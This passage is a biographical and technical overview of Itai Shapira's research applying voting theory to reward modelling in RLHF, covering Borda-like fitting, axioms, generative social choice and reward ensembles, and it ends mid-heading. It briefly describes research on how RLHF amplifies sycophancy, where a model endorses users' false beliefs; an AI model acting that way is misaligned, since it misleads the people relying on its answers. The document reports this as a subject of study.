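# Itai Shapira: career and research on social choice and AI alignment

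## Education, career and collaborators

Itai Shapira is a doctoral student in computer science at Harvard University. He works on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences combine into a collective decision. He also studies how that theory can be applied to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values.

The two fields meet in the training of chatbots. Developers ask people to compare pairs of responses, fit a score to those comparisons, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters often disagree, partly from carelessness and partly because they want different things, but the training usually has to produce one score per response. Shapira and his co-authors study what happens to this disagreement during training.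 They have argued that RLHF behaves like a voting rule with known defects, and that developers could represent disagreement instead of averaging it out. They have also argued that RLHF can amplify raters' preference for agreement into sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's stated or implied belief even when it is false.

### From Jerusalem to Harvard

According to his personal page, Shapira studied mathematics and economics at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, where he graduated as valedictorian and worked with the computer scientist Jeff Rosenschein and the economist Assaf Romm. Rosenschein also supervised the doctorate of Ariel Procaccia, who is now Shapira's adviser. Procaccia received that degree from the same university in 2009 for a thesis on computational voting theory, according to the fellowship profile *Ariel Procaccia 2006-2007*.

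After his degree, Shapira spent four years as a quantitative researcher at the investment firm WorldQuant. He worked mainly on alpha research in equity markets, the search for patterns that predict which shares will outperform the market. He then moved to Harvard, where the Nicole A. Chen and Karina A. Chen Graduate Student Research Fellowship supports him. Harvard's EconCS Group, which works on the border of economics and computer science, lists him among Procaccia's doctoral students. He was still at Harvard in mid-2026. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey that appeared that June, lists Harvard as his affiliation, as does *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), a paper for that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

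Procaccia holds the Alfred and Rebecca Lin chair of computer science at Harvard and is also a visiting researcher at Meta Superintelligence Labs. He was applying voting to machine decisions some years before chatbots became a mass product. In a 2019 talk he described a framework called virtual democracy, in which people vote on example dilemmas and a learning algorithm fits models of their preferences. When a new dilemma comes up, the system predicts how people would vote and combines the predicted votes with a voting rule. Its applications include a prototype for ethical choices by self-driving cars and a tool that helps a Pittsburgh non-profit allocate food donations. RLHF also learns from people's judgements, but it pools them first and fits one model to the pool, so there is no separate step at which anyone chooses a voting rule.

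### The turn to AI alignment

Shapira's projects from 2023 come from rather different fields, and he wrote two of them alone. *Market Power and Dropping Strategies* is about one-to-one matching markets, in which each participant on one side pairs with at most one on the other. A participant can try to manipulate the matching procedure with a dropping strategy, which means ranking partners honestly but leaving out some acceptable ones. Shapira introduced a "dropping lemma" and a concept of market power to simplify the analysis of these strategies. The other solo paper, *Expressivity of Shallow and Deep Neural Networks for Polynomial Approximation*, is a theoretical study of how many neurons a network needs to approximate a product of several variables, and how much depth matters compared with overall size.

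The earliest joint paper with Procaccia on Itai Shapira's page in dblp, a computer science bibliography, is *Optimal Engagement-Diversity Tradeoffs in Social Media*. The six-author paper uses theory and data to examine whether high engagement on social media platforms inevitably leads to echo chambers. Two of Shapira's later concerns already appear in it, namely systems that give people what they respond to and the loss of diversity that may result.

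The fourth project was *Generative Social Choice*, which uses a language model inside a voting procedure to write statements representing a group's opinions. In June 2023 OpenAI awarded the project a grant for experiments in democratic processes that would set the rules AI systems follow. The paper appeared at the ACM Conference on Economics and Computation (EC) in 2024, and the full version appeared in the *Journal of the ACM* in 2026.

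Halpern and colleagues distinguish between AI for social choice, which uses language models to help groups deliberate and decide, and social choice for AI, which uses voting theory to diagnose problems in training and redesign it. *Generative Social Choice* belongs to the first kind. Shapira moved to the second in May 2024 with *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, which was among the 2.1% of submissions that the machine learning conference NeurIPS selected for spotlight presentations that year. Most of his work since then has been on alignment.

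A second spotlight at the same conference went to *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, on inferring from a decision-maker's past choices how that person trades one individual's welfare against another's. The candidate rules are weighted power means, which turn the utilities $u_1, \dots, u_n$ of $n$ people into one number,

$$M_p(u) = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, u_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p},$$

where the weights $w_i$ add up to 1 and the exponent $p$ sets how much the worse-off count. For two equally weighted people with utilities 1 and 4, the setting $p = 1$ gives the plain average, 2.5. As $p$ approaches 0 the value falls to 2, and as $p$ goes to minus infinity it falls to 1, the utility of the worse-off person alone. The authors worked out how many past decisions a learner needs in order to recover such a rule, both when the data are numerical ratings and when they are only rankings.

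*Bias Detection via Signaling*, also at NeurIPS 2024, is less related to alignment. It studies how to tell from people's actions, after they receive new information, whether they revise their beliefs as probability theory prescribes or cling to their earlier ones. *Incentives in Federated Learning With Heterogeneous Agents*, from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2026, studies parties with different data who train a shared model while keeping that data to themselves. Contributing takes resources and everyone benefits from the result, so each party has a reason to leave the work to the others.

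In 2024 he also co-wrote two papers on optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a neural network's weights during training. *A New Perspective on Shampoo's Preconditioner* and *SOAP* are unrelated to his work on preferences. His co-authors on both included Lucas Janson and Sham Kakade, who co-directs Harvard's Kempner Institute.

Kakade also helps to lead the AI Institute for Societal Decision Making (AI-SDM), which Aarti Singh of Carnegie Mellon University directs. The US National Science Foundation committed $20 million to it over five years, according to the Kempner Institute's *Kakade to Co-Lead Autonomous Decision Research at New NSF AI Institute*. Singh is a co-author of *Learning Social Welfare Functions*. Shapira comes closest to a general statement of his outlook in an article about the institute's research, *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, written with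 Xiong and Singh. They write that disagreements in human feedback "are often substantive rather than noise" and that fitting one reward model compresses them into a majoritarian compromise. They therefore treat alignment as a problem of preference aggregation. Their use of "often" allows that some disagreement is error, but their position does not include a way to tell which disagreements are.

### Collaborators, credit and funding

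In *Working Papers*, Procaccia lists ten papers with Shapira since 2024. The table gives each paper's other co-authors and, for many of them, their posts or affiliations at the time.

| Paper | Venue | Co-authors besides Procaccia |
|---|---|---|
| *Optimal Engagement-Diversity Tradeoffs in Social Media* | ACM Web Conference 2024 | Daniel Halpern (Harvard PhD student), Manuel Wüthrich (Harvard postdoc), Fabian Baumann, Iyad Rahwan |
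| *Generative Social Choice* | EC 2024; *Journal of the ACM* 2026 | Sara Fish and Gili Rusak (Harvard PhD students), David C. Parkes (Harvard professor), Manuel Wüthrich (Harvard postdoc), Paul Gölz (Cornell from 2024) |
| *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* | NeurIPS 2024 | Daniel Halpern (Harvard PhD student), Evi Micha (Harvard postdoc), Luise Ge, Yevgeniy Vorobeychik, Junlin Wu |
| *Learning Social Welfare Functions* | NeurIPS 2024 | Aarti Singh (Carnegie Mellon professor), Kanad Shrikar Pardeshi |
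| *Bias Detection via Signaling* | NeurIPS 2024 | Yiling Chen (Harvard professor), Tao Lin (Harvard PhD student), Aaditya Ramdas |
| *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* | NeurIPS 2025 | Daniel Halpern (Harvard PhD, 2025), Evi Micha (University of Southern California) |
| *Incentives in Federated Learning With Heterogeneous Agents* | ICLR 2026 | Han Shao (Harvard postdoc to 2025, then Maryland) |
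| *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* | ICML 2026 | Daniel Halpern (Google Research), Hadi Khalaf, Flavio P. Calmon, Serena Lutong Wang |
| *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* | ICML 2026 | Gerdus Benadè (Boston University) |
| *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* | *SIGecom Exchanges*, June 2026 | Daniel Halpern (Google Research), Evi Micha (University of Southern California), Benjamin Schiffer and Shirley Zhang (Harvard) |

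These researchers form a fairly close circle. In *Alumni*, Procaccia lists six of them as his former doctoral students and postdocs: Benadè, Gölz, Halpern, Micha, Shao and Wüthrich. They also cite one another's work. Of the five theorems in the survey by Halpern and colleagues, two come from earlier papers by some of the survey's own authors and two more from a paper whose first author is Gölz. This doesn't weaken the theorems, because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on who wrote it. But it is a reason for more care about which properties are worth proving theorems about, because that is a judgment on which the same people are agreeing with one another.

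The order of names on most of these papers doesn't show who did what, because theoretical computer scientists usually list authors alphabetically. Seven of the ten papers follow that order, which puts Shapira near the end. His personal page lists him first on every project, so the same paper can appear with two different orders. The order is more informative on the other three papers. Pardeshi comes first on *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, Khalaf on *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, and Shapira on the sycophancy paper. He is also the corresponding author of the sycophancy paper, which makes it the clearest case of work he led. He is the corresponding author of the survey too, although its names are in alphabetical order. The ideas in the remaining papers are best credited to all their authors together.

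Shapira and colleagues disclose that AI models assisted with the sycophancy paper's conceptual development, software and writing, which further complicates credit. Halpern and colleagues disclose similar help with the survey's concepts and writing. Both groups say they exercised research judgement at every stage and fully endorse the result. Neither group names the models or says which ideas began with them.

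The sycophancy paper had partial support from the National Science Foundation, the US Office of Naval Research and two non-profits, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Foresight Institute.

### Reward models, the Bradley–Terry formula and axioms

RLHF has two stages. In the first, annotators compare two candidate responses to a prompt and say which is better. The developer uses many such choices to fit a reward model, a learned function that gives each response to a prompt a numerical score. In the second stage, the developer adjusts the language model towards high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from the base policy, the model's distribution over responses before this optimisation. This stage uses the scores without consulting the annotators again, so it cannot recover a minority's view that the scores don't reflect.

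To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model. Write $r(y)$ for the score of response $y$ and $r(y')$ for the score of a rival $y'$. Then the probability that an annotator prefers $y$ is

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}.$$

If two responses have equal scores, the annotator has a 50% chance of preferring either one. With a score gap of 1, the chance that the annotator prefers the higher-scoring response is 73%, and with a gap of 2 it is 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score wouldn't change these probabilities.

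Fitting the reward model means using the formula in reverse, to find the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The computer does this by minimising the total of a penalty on each comparison, $\log(1 + e^{-g})$, where $g$ is the score of the response the annotator chose minus the score of the one they rejected. The penalty is about 0.31 if the chosen response scores one point higher and about 1.31 if it scores one point lower. When annotators contradict one another, no set of scores can make every penalty small, and the fitted scores are a compromise that gives the lowest total.

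Now suppose that 73% of annotators prefer $y$ and 27% prefer $y'$. It could be that everybody perceives the same modest difference in quality and about a quarter of them choose $y'$ by mistake. Or nearly three quarters could firmly want $y$ while the rest just as firmly want $y'$. The tallies and the fitted gap of about 1 are the same in both cases. Halpern and colleagues make this point with an even split, where one comparison per annotator cannot distinguish an indifferent population from one divided between strong opposing preferences. In the first case, the reward model estimates something real, and more data will improve it. In the second, there is no single true score to find, and fitting one favors some people's preferences over others'.

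Social choice theorists judge procedures of that second sort by axioms. An axiom here is a property that a rule for combining preferences is required to satisfy. Unanimity, for example, requires one response to score higher than another if every annotator prefers it. A theorist who wants to show that a rule satisfies an axiom has to prove it for every possible set of preferences, whereas a single counterexample, even a contrived one, is enough to show that the rule fails. A proof of failure therefore carries less practical weight, because it shows that something can go wrong but not how often.

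## The view that training on human feedback is a form of voting

Any procedure that turns conflicting preferences into a single ranking is a voting rule, even if its designers don't think of it as one. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) apply this idea to RLHF in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, arguing that learning a reward function from many people's comparisons "largely falls within the scope of social choice theory".

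Ge and colleagues reject, for alignment, the statistical view that annotators give noisy measurements of one true ranking. When annotators disagree because their values or priorities differ, fitting a model to their feedback settles the conflict by a rule that nobody openly chose. Ge and colleagues propose to judge that rule by axioms. Their argument has much less force for questions such as arithmetic problems, where a dissenting annotator has probably made a mistake.

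### The Borda rule inside the reward model

To see which rule the fit applies, suppose that every response can have its own score and that annotators compare all pairs equally often. Of five annotators, three rank the responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 3 to 2, so it is the Condorcet winner, an option that a majority prefers to each other option. But B has 7 pairwise wins (2 against A and 5 against C), while A has 6 and C has 2. The Bradley–Terry fit puts B first, with a score about 0.3 above A's and 1.5 above C's.

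| Contest | Annotators who prefer the first response | Share that the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The prediction is wrong for every pair, and for A against B it even has the wrong winner. The totals are right, though. B's actual shares are 40% against A and 100% against C, which add up to 140%, and its predicted shares of 58% and 82% add up to 140% too. The same holds for A and C. At the lowest total penalty, no small change to any one score can bring an improvement, and this condition works out as

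$$\sum_{z \neq y} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(z))}} = \sum_{z \neq y} P(y \succ z)$$

for each response $y$. The right-hand side adds up the shares of annotators who prefer $y$ to each rival $z$. That total is what the Borda rule uses to rank options: how often voters prefer an option to the others, added over all voters. The left-hand side grows with $r(y)$, so responses with more wins must have higher scores. An unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit therefore ranks responses exactly as the Borda rule does.

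Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results, and note that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Lowell Bruce Anderson and co-authors stated the link to Borda in nearly its present form in 2009, and Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell restated it for RLHF in 2024.

The Borda rule rewards broad acceptability. This can be useful, since a compromise that nobody strongly objects to will beat a response that a narrow majority loves and everyone else hates. Critics reply that the rule favours bland options over distinctive ones. Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting and discard the size of the split. Halpern and colleagues point out that this small technical step replaces Borda with the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many pairwise majority contests they win. In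 the example, this changes the winner to A, which wins two contests to B's one.

Borda also has a weakness that matters more for language models than for elections. Suppose the model that generates candidate responses also produces A′, a paraphrase of A that all five annotators rank just below the original. Now A has 11 wins and B has 9, so A comes first, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B. Language models produce many paraphrases, and how many end up in the data depends partly on chance. Procaccia, Benjamin Schiffer and Shirley Zhang proved in 2025 that standard reward fitting is sensitive to near-duplicates in this way. Their remedy weights each response by the share of the response space that lies closer to it than to any other candidate, so responses in crowded regions count less. With this weighting and a mild penalty on large scores, adding a near-duplicate barely changes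 the other scores. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that somebody still has to decide how to measure closeness.

### Linear social choice

Voters in a textbook election rank every candidate, whereas a reward model must score responses that nobody has compared. Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig discuss how such differences affect the use of well-known voting results in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024). Ge and colleagues built this one into their model. They describe each response $y$ by a list of numerical features $x_y$, such as a language model's internal representation of the text, and compute its score as a weighted sum,

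$$r_\theta(y) = \langle \theta, x_y \rangle = \theta_1 x_{y,1} + \dots + \theta_d x_{y,d}.$$

Training adjusts only the weights $\theta$ and leaves the features fixed. Each annotator also ranks responses by a weighted sum of these features, using their own private weights. The paper calls this setting linear social choice.

The main novelty of voting with linear rewards is that some rankings become impossible. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives a simple example with three responses whose single feature takes the values 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight orders them one way and a negative weight reverses the order, so a linear reward can express only two of the six possible rankings. An ordinary voting rule may produce one of the other four.

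Ge and colleagues focus on two axioms. Unanimity, which they call Pareto optimality, requires the rule to rank one response above another if every annotator prefers it. Pairwise majority consistency requires the rule to return the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if one exists and the reward model can express it. Even the unrestricted fit fails the majority axiom in the five-annotator example, because the majority ranking is A, B, C and the fit returns B, A, C. It satisfies unanimity, as Borda always does, because a response that everyone prefers to another collects more wins.

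In the linear model, the fit can also violate unanimity. The theorem covers every penalty function that is strictly convex, or convex and never smaller for a larger error, as long as some score gap has a lower penalty than a tie. It therefore covers the Bradley–Terry penalty and the hinge loss, which is also common in machine learning. For each such penalty, there is a set of responses and annotators on which the fit violates both axioms.

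The proof starts with three responses and two features: $a$ at (2, 1), $b$ at (1, 1) and $c$ at (0, 0). Let two thirds of annotators rank them $a$, $b$, $c$ and the rest rank them in reverse. The best Bradley–Terry weights are about 0.47 for the first feature and 0 for the second. Next, add a close copy of each response. The copies of $a$ and $b$ differ from the originals by a tiny amount $-\varepsilon$ in the first feature, and the copy $c'$ sits at $(-\varepsilon, \varepsilon/2)$. The majority has private weights (1, 3), which put $c'$ ahead of $c$ by $\varepsilon/2$, and the minority has weights $(-1, 0)$, which put it ahead by $\varepsilon$. So everyone prefers $c'$. The additions hardly change the fitted weights, however, and those put $c'$ behind $c$ by about $0.47\varepsilon$. (Nasipuri and colleagues note that the original proof contains an incorrect parameter vector and that a correction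 saves the theorem. The weights (1, 3) are one choice that works.)

The failure occurs because the responses share parameters. If $c'$ had its own score, training could raise it. In the linear model, the same two weights that order $c'$ and $c$ must also fit the conflicting comparisons among $a$, $b$ and $c$. Those three differ from each other far more than $c'$ differs from $c$, so their comparisons dominate the total penalty, while reversing two almost identical responses adds little more penalty than a tie. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare this to a limited budget. Disagreement stops the weights from growing without bound, because large weights incur a heavy penalty on each comparison that goes the other way. Comparisons that are frequent, or that involve very different responses, then have the most influence over how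 the limited weights are set.

### A rule that satisfies the axioms

Ge and colleagues first tried a small fix, penalising the reward model only for disagreeing with majorities. This guarantees majority consistency but not unanimity. They proved that in the linear model no rule can guarantee unanimity if it uses only the direction of each pairwise majority. The rule must also take into account which preferences are unanimous.

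Their proposal is leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It works as follows:

1. Record every pair on which all annotators agree. The final ranking must respect all of these.
2. Give each response its Copeland score, the number of others that it beats by majority.
3. For first place, try the responses in order of Copeland score. For each one, check whether any weights $\theta$ would put it first while respecting the unanimous pairs, and take the first response that passes.
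4. Keep that choice fixed and fill second place in the same way, then third, and so on down.

Each check is a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. It tests whether any weights score the higher-ranked response in every required pair at least one point above the lower-ranked one. Ranking all $m$ responses takes at most on the order of $m^2$ checks.

The rule satisfies unanimity, pairwise majority consistency, majority consistency and winner monotonicity. Majority consistency means that a response most annotators rank first comes first. Winner monotonicity means that the top response stays on top if an annotator moves it up. In the five-annotator example, the rule ranks the responses A, B, C if the features allow every ranking.

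Using the rule to train a chatbot would be harder. For every pair of responses, it requires knowing which one the majority prefers and whether the preference is unanimous, but real annotators each judge only a few pairs. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating this information from samples, or fitting a preference model for each annotator and using it to rank all the responses. The rule also depends on the assumption that a linear function can reproduce each annotator's ranking. Without that assumption, there may be no weights that respect all the unanimous preferences, and then, as Nasipuri and colleagues point out, the rule cannot choose even a first-place response. Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical and say that they weren't trying to outperform existing RLHF methods.

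### How much the failures matter

The theorem establishes that bad cases exist, but the case in its proof is mild, because the fit reverses the order of two nearly identical responses by a tiny margin. The theorem also assumes that the features are fixed, although developers often train them together with the weights. Its assumption of complete rankings is less of a weakness, because it means the fit can fail even with every annotator's opinion on every pair.

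Hollender and Kraiczy showed that a more flexible reward model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. They kept the annotators linear but let the reward be a polynomial of any fixed degree, and both axioms still failed. Unanimity also failed for small neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and suitable limits on the size of their parameters. For polynomials of degree $d$, their counterexample uses $d(d+1)+2$ responses, so degree 10 takes 112. The Bradley–Terry fit respects unanimity on any given set of responses once the model is flexible enough to score each one freely, but for any polynomial degree there is a larger set on which unanimity fails. They conjecture that the same is true of deep networks and transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

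They also found that linear rewards respect unanimity if the comparisons are chosen to cover every direction in feature space evenly and all the feature differences have equal length. Majority consistency still fails, but Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it is always desirable. If 51% of annotators have one set of weights and 49% have another, the axiom requires the first set outright, and it would require the second if two in a hundred annotators changed sides, though many people would prefer a blend.

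The best available figures on how often a learned reward reverses a group's preferences come from Nasipuri and colleagues. They used data from the Habermas Machine, a system that writes statements for groups deliberating on political and social questions. Five people ranked four statements on each topic. The researchers fitted a linear Bradley–Terry reward to 500 topics at a time, and it reversed 2.24% of the unanimous preferences and 22.71% of the other majority preferences. A linear reward fitted specifically to avoid reversals reduced those figures to 0.44% and 1.72%, so most of the errors came from the penalty function rather than the limits of linear scoring. Violations of unanimity were uncommon, and the more frequent failures concerned agreement with majorities, which is the more debatable axiom.

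The researchers measured these error rates on the same comparisons they used for fitting, with features from a small general-purpose text encoder. A similar measurement on the large reward models behind commercial chatbots would be more informative, but none seems to be public.

Unanimity is also rare in large groups. If annotators mislabel a pair 2% of the time, a preference that 100 of them share will look unanimous only about 13% of the time. Halpern and colleagues accept that perfect agreement is unlikely in practice, but defend the axiom as a minimum standard that every standard voting rule meets in the classical setting. Hollender and Kraiczy defend it more practically, by treating written principles such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as the voters. With three voters unanimity is common, and a reward model that scores a response higher than one that is better on all three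 principles is plainly wrong.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, avoid the choice between axioms and ask how much average satisfaction a training method can lose. Their measure, distortion, is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method delivers, in the worst case. They put each person's utilities between 0 and 1 and let a parameter $\beta$ set how reliably people choose the option they like better. When each annotator makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

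$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

in some cases. At $\beta = 5$, people choose an option worth 1 over an option worth 0 more than 99% of the time, yet the bound is still about 2.5. In the worst case, then, no method can promise more than about 40% of the achievable average.

Borda does worse than this minimum. Its distortion is at least about $\beta$ when $\beta$ is large, and at most of order $\beta^2$. Training directly on pairwise preferences, without a reward model, reaches the minimum. The gap widens when developers limit how far the language model may move from the base policy, as they usually do. RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially in $\beta$, and is unbounded for some ways of choosing the pairs. These are again worst cases, but much of the loss in them comes from the aggregation method and not just from scarce data. Better data would also help.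 Halpern and colleagues report that under mild conditions two comparisons per annotator, instead of one, are enough to identify the mix of preferences in a population.

### Whether preferences are the right target

The voting view assumes that annotators' choices are votes worth counting, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues dispute in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argue that people construct preferences from values, norms and reasons, so preferences are evidence of what matters, not what an AI system should aim at. They add that annotators usually aren't expressing personal wishes. Developers ask them which response is more helpful or less harmful, and they judge how well each response meets that standard.

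On this account, even a perfectly fair count can produce a bad result. If most annotators don't notice antisemitic tropes, a model trained on their majority judgement will cause harm. Developers also shouldn't necessarily build a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories just because most users would enjoy it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead propose aligning each system with standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and having the affected parties negotiate them. They still see a place for social choice in this process, and suggest, for instance, giving more weight to the people whom a harm would affect most, or giving copyright holders a veto.

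The survey by Halpern and colleagues bears on this position, though it doesn't argue against it directly. Halpern and colleagues describe the goal of alignment as establishing fair principles for incorporating people's different values, which is close to what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want from negotiation. They also note that a written constitution for an AI system is itself made by aggregating views about principles, and that someone must still use discretion when those principles conflict. Negotiated standards would therefore move the aggregation problem to an earlier stage without removing it.

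That is a good answer to the claim that alignment can do without aggregation, but it doesn't address the point about annotators' labels. If the labels are judgements against a shared standard, some disagreement is error, and the statistical view that Ge and colleagues reject is reasonable for those cases. The axioms also take the votes as given, so they can't be used to decide which question to put to annotators, or to check whether the people most likely to notice a harm are among them.

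## The view that disagreement should be represented instead of averaged away

A voting rule can satisfy unanimity and majority consistency and still leave a large minority unrepresented, because it produces a single ranking. In a second line of work, Shapira and his co-authors replace the single output with a small set of outputs that serve different parts of the population. They have tried this with written statements, reward models and comparisons of chatbots.

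### Several statements in place of one

An ordinary vote needs a list of options written beforehand. The ballot in the 2016 Brexit referendum, for example, offered no compromise between the status quo and a clean break. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to write the options. Participants describe their opinions in their own words, and the process returns a slate, a short list of statements that may contradict one another. The Habermas Machine, by contrast, looks for one statement that the whole group can accept.

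The process queries the language model in two ways. A discriminative query predicts how highly person $i$ would rate a statement $\alpha$, written as the utility $u_i(\alpha)$. A generative query takes a group of people and a number $r$, and returns the statement whose $r$-th highest rating in that group is as high as possible. The statement only has to please one person if $r$ is 1, but it has to be tolerable even to the least satisfied member if $r$ is the size of the group.

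To represent $n$ people with $k$ statements, the process makes a generative query with $r = n/k$. It then uses discriminative queries to find the $n/k$ people who like the new statement most, assigns them to it, and repeats with the remaining people. With 100 people and five statements, each round assigns 20 people to a statement.

Fish and colleagues prove that the resulting slate satisfies an axiom they call balanced justified representation. It requires a way to assign equal numbers of people to each statement so that no group of at least $n/k$ people would all rate some statement $\alpha$ at or above some level $\theta$ but all rate their assigned statements below $\theta$. The statement $\alpha$ can be any statement, including one that nobody has written.

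To prove this, suppose such a group existed, and take the first round in which the process assigned one of its members. The whole group was still unassigned at the start of that round, so at least one possible statement, $\alpha$, had $n/k$ ratings of $\theta$ or higher. The generative query returns the best statement by that measure, so everyone assigned in that round, including the group's own member, rates their statement at $\theta$ or higher, which is a contradiction.

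This guarantee is fairly weak, since only one member of the group has to reach the level $\theta$. In a like-minded group of 20, the other 19 could all fall below it. A stronger axiom would require that there be no statement that every member of the group prefers to what they received, but sometimes no slate can satisfy it.

The proof also assumes that the language model answers perfectly, and a generative query may have to cover every participant at once. Fish and colleagues show that if each query covers at most an eighth of the participants, the number of queries needed can grow exponentially in the worst case. But these worst cases are contrived, with a huge number of statements that each appeal to only one small set of people. If opinions have more structure, a random sample of participants is very likely to be enough, and the sample size needed doesn't depend on the size of the population.

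In August 2024, the researchers recruited 100 US residents who matched the population in gender and 2020 voting behaviour, and asked for their views on abortion. The language model was GPT-4o from OpenAI, whose grant partly funded the project. Its predictions of participants' ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. The model handled generative queries badly when each was posed as a single request, so the researchers grouped participants with similar views, had the model write a statement for each group, and kept the one with the best predicted ratings. Three of the five final statements were clearly pro-choice and one was pro-life. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship.

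A new sample of 100 residents then rated the slate, and 84 of them said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", the top two levels, though the researchers assigned people to statements after seeing the ratings, choosing the equal blocs with the highest average. The researchers also had GPT-4o write five statements directly from all the answers, with no voting procedure, and that slate scored 78 by the same method. Much of the success therefore seems to come from the language model's skill at writing statements, with the voting procedure adding a modest improvement.

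When the stakes are high, Fish and colleagues suggest checking the model's slate with a final vote that also includes statements participants wrote themselves. They suggest adopting the slate only if none of those statements reveals a violation of the axiom.

Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, describe the original implementation as largely a proof of concept and extend it. Their guarantee weakens gradually as the model's answers become less accurate, whereas the original guarantee fails. They also replace the fixed number of statements with a word limit, divided among opinions in proportion to their support. If nine people in ten hold one view, statements of that view get nine tenths of the words, so readers won't think opinion is evenly split. Their system outperformed four simpler methods in four tests using drug reviews and an online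 deliberation about improving a city.

### Matching the split in the votes

A slate is useful to someone who wants to know what a population thinks, but a chatbot user usually expects one answer. For this setting, *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing the single reward model with a reward ensemble, a small weighted set of reward models. The developer then tunes a separate language model to each of these reward models.

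The ensemble works like a small electorate. For any two responses, each reward model $r_j$ votes for the one it scores higher, and its vote has weight $\alpha_j$. The ensemble's support for $y$ over $y'$ is therefore

$$\hat p(y, y') = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j \, \mathbf{1}[\,r_j(y) > r_j(y')\,],$$

where the weights add up to 1 and the bracket counts as 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Let $p^\star(y,y')$ be the share of annotators who prefer $y$. The ensemble is $\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated if

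$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p(y,y') - p^\star(y,y'))^2\big] \le \varepsilon,$$

where the average is over prompts and over pairs of responses from the base policy.

Suppose that 70% of annotators prefer $y$ and 30% prefer $y'$. A single reward model can only predict that all of them prefer the same response. The best prediction is $y$, with a squared error of $(1-0.7)^2 = 0.09$. Two models that disagree, with weights 0.7 and 0.3, have no error. The same approach works for the five annotators in the Borda example, where the Bradley–Terry fit got every share wrong. Using one reward model for each of their two rankings, with weights 0.6 and 0.4, gives all three shares correctly.

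A single ordinary reward model can represent a 70/30 split through a score gap of about 0.85, but the split may be lost in the next stage. If training pushes the language model hard towards high scores, the model will give the higher-scoring response almost every time, however narrow the gap. That is why the definition counts only which response scores higher. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that this is an approximation, and that it is most accurate when the penalty for leaving the base policy is weak.

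Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, even for one prompt and a finite list of responses with exactly known vote shares, so no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case unless P = NP. But an approximate ensemble can be small. If an ensemble gives equal weight to the reward functions of $k$ randomly drawn annotators, the share of them that prefers $y$ has a variance of $p^\star(1-p^\star)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. Some ensemble of about $1/(4\varepsilon)$ models must therefore achieve an error of $\varepsilon$. For an error of 0.01, or a typical miss of ten percentage points, 25 models are enough regardless of the number of annotators. This proves that a good ensemble exists, but nobody can build one this way because annotators' full reward functions are never visible.

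The practical method adds one reward model at a time. The first learns from the share of annotators who preferred each response, and not just from the majority's choice. The researchers then calculate how far the ensemble's prediction is from the true share on each comparison, and train the next model on these errors. After each addition they readjust all the weights. They tried the method on four public datasets:

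| Dataset | Comparisons | Average judgements per comparison | Average share choosing the majority option |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4 | 63% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 (scores from AI models) | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.56 | 84% |

On all four datasets, ensembles of two to four models had a lower error on prompts held back from training than any single model that always picks one side could achieve. The gains tapered off at around six models. The models in each ensemble also ranked responses differently, though less so on Reddit TL;DR, a dataset of post summaries.

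This is good evidence against training on majority labels alone. It is weaker evidence against a Bradley–Terry model whose score gaps are read as probabilities, since those probabilities can represent a split in opinion. The researchers also used the responses that each reward model scored highest among 100 candidates as a stand-in for tuning a chatbot to that model, which would have taken more compute.

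### Hidden groups, fringe views and deployment

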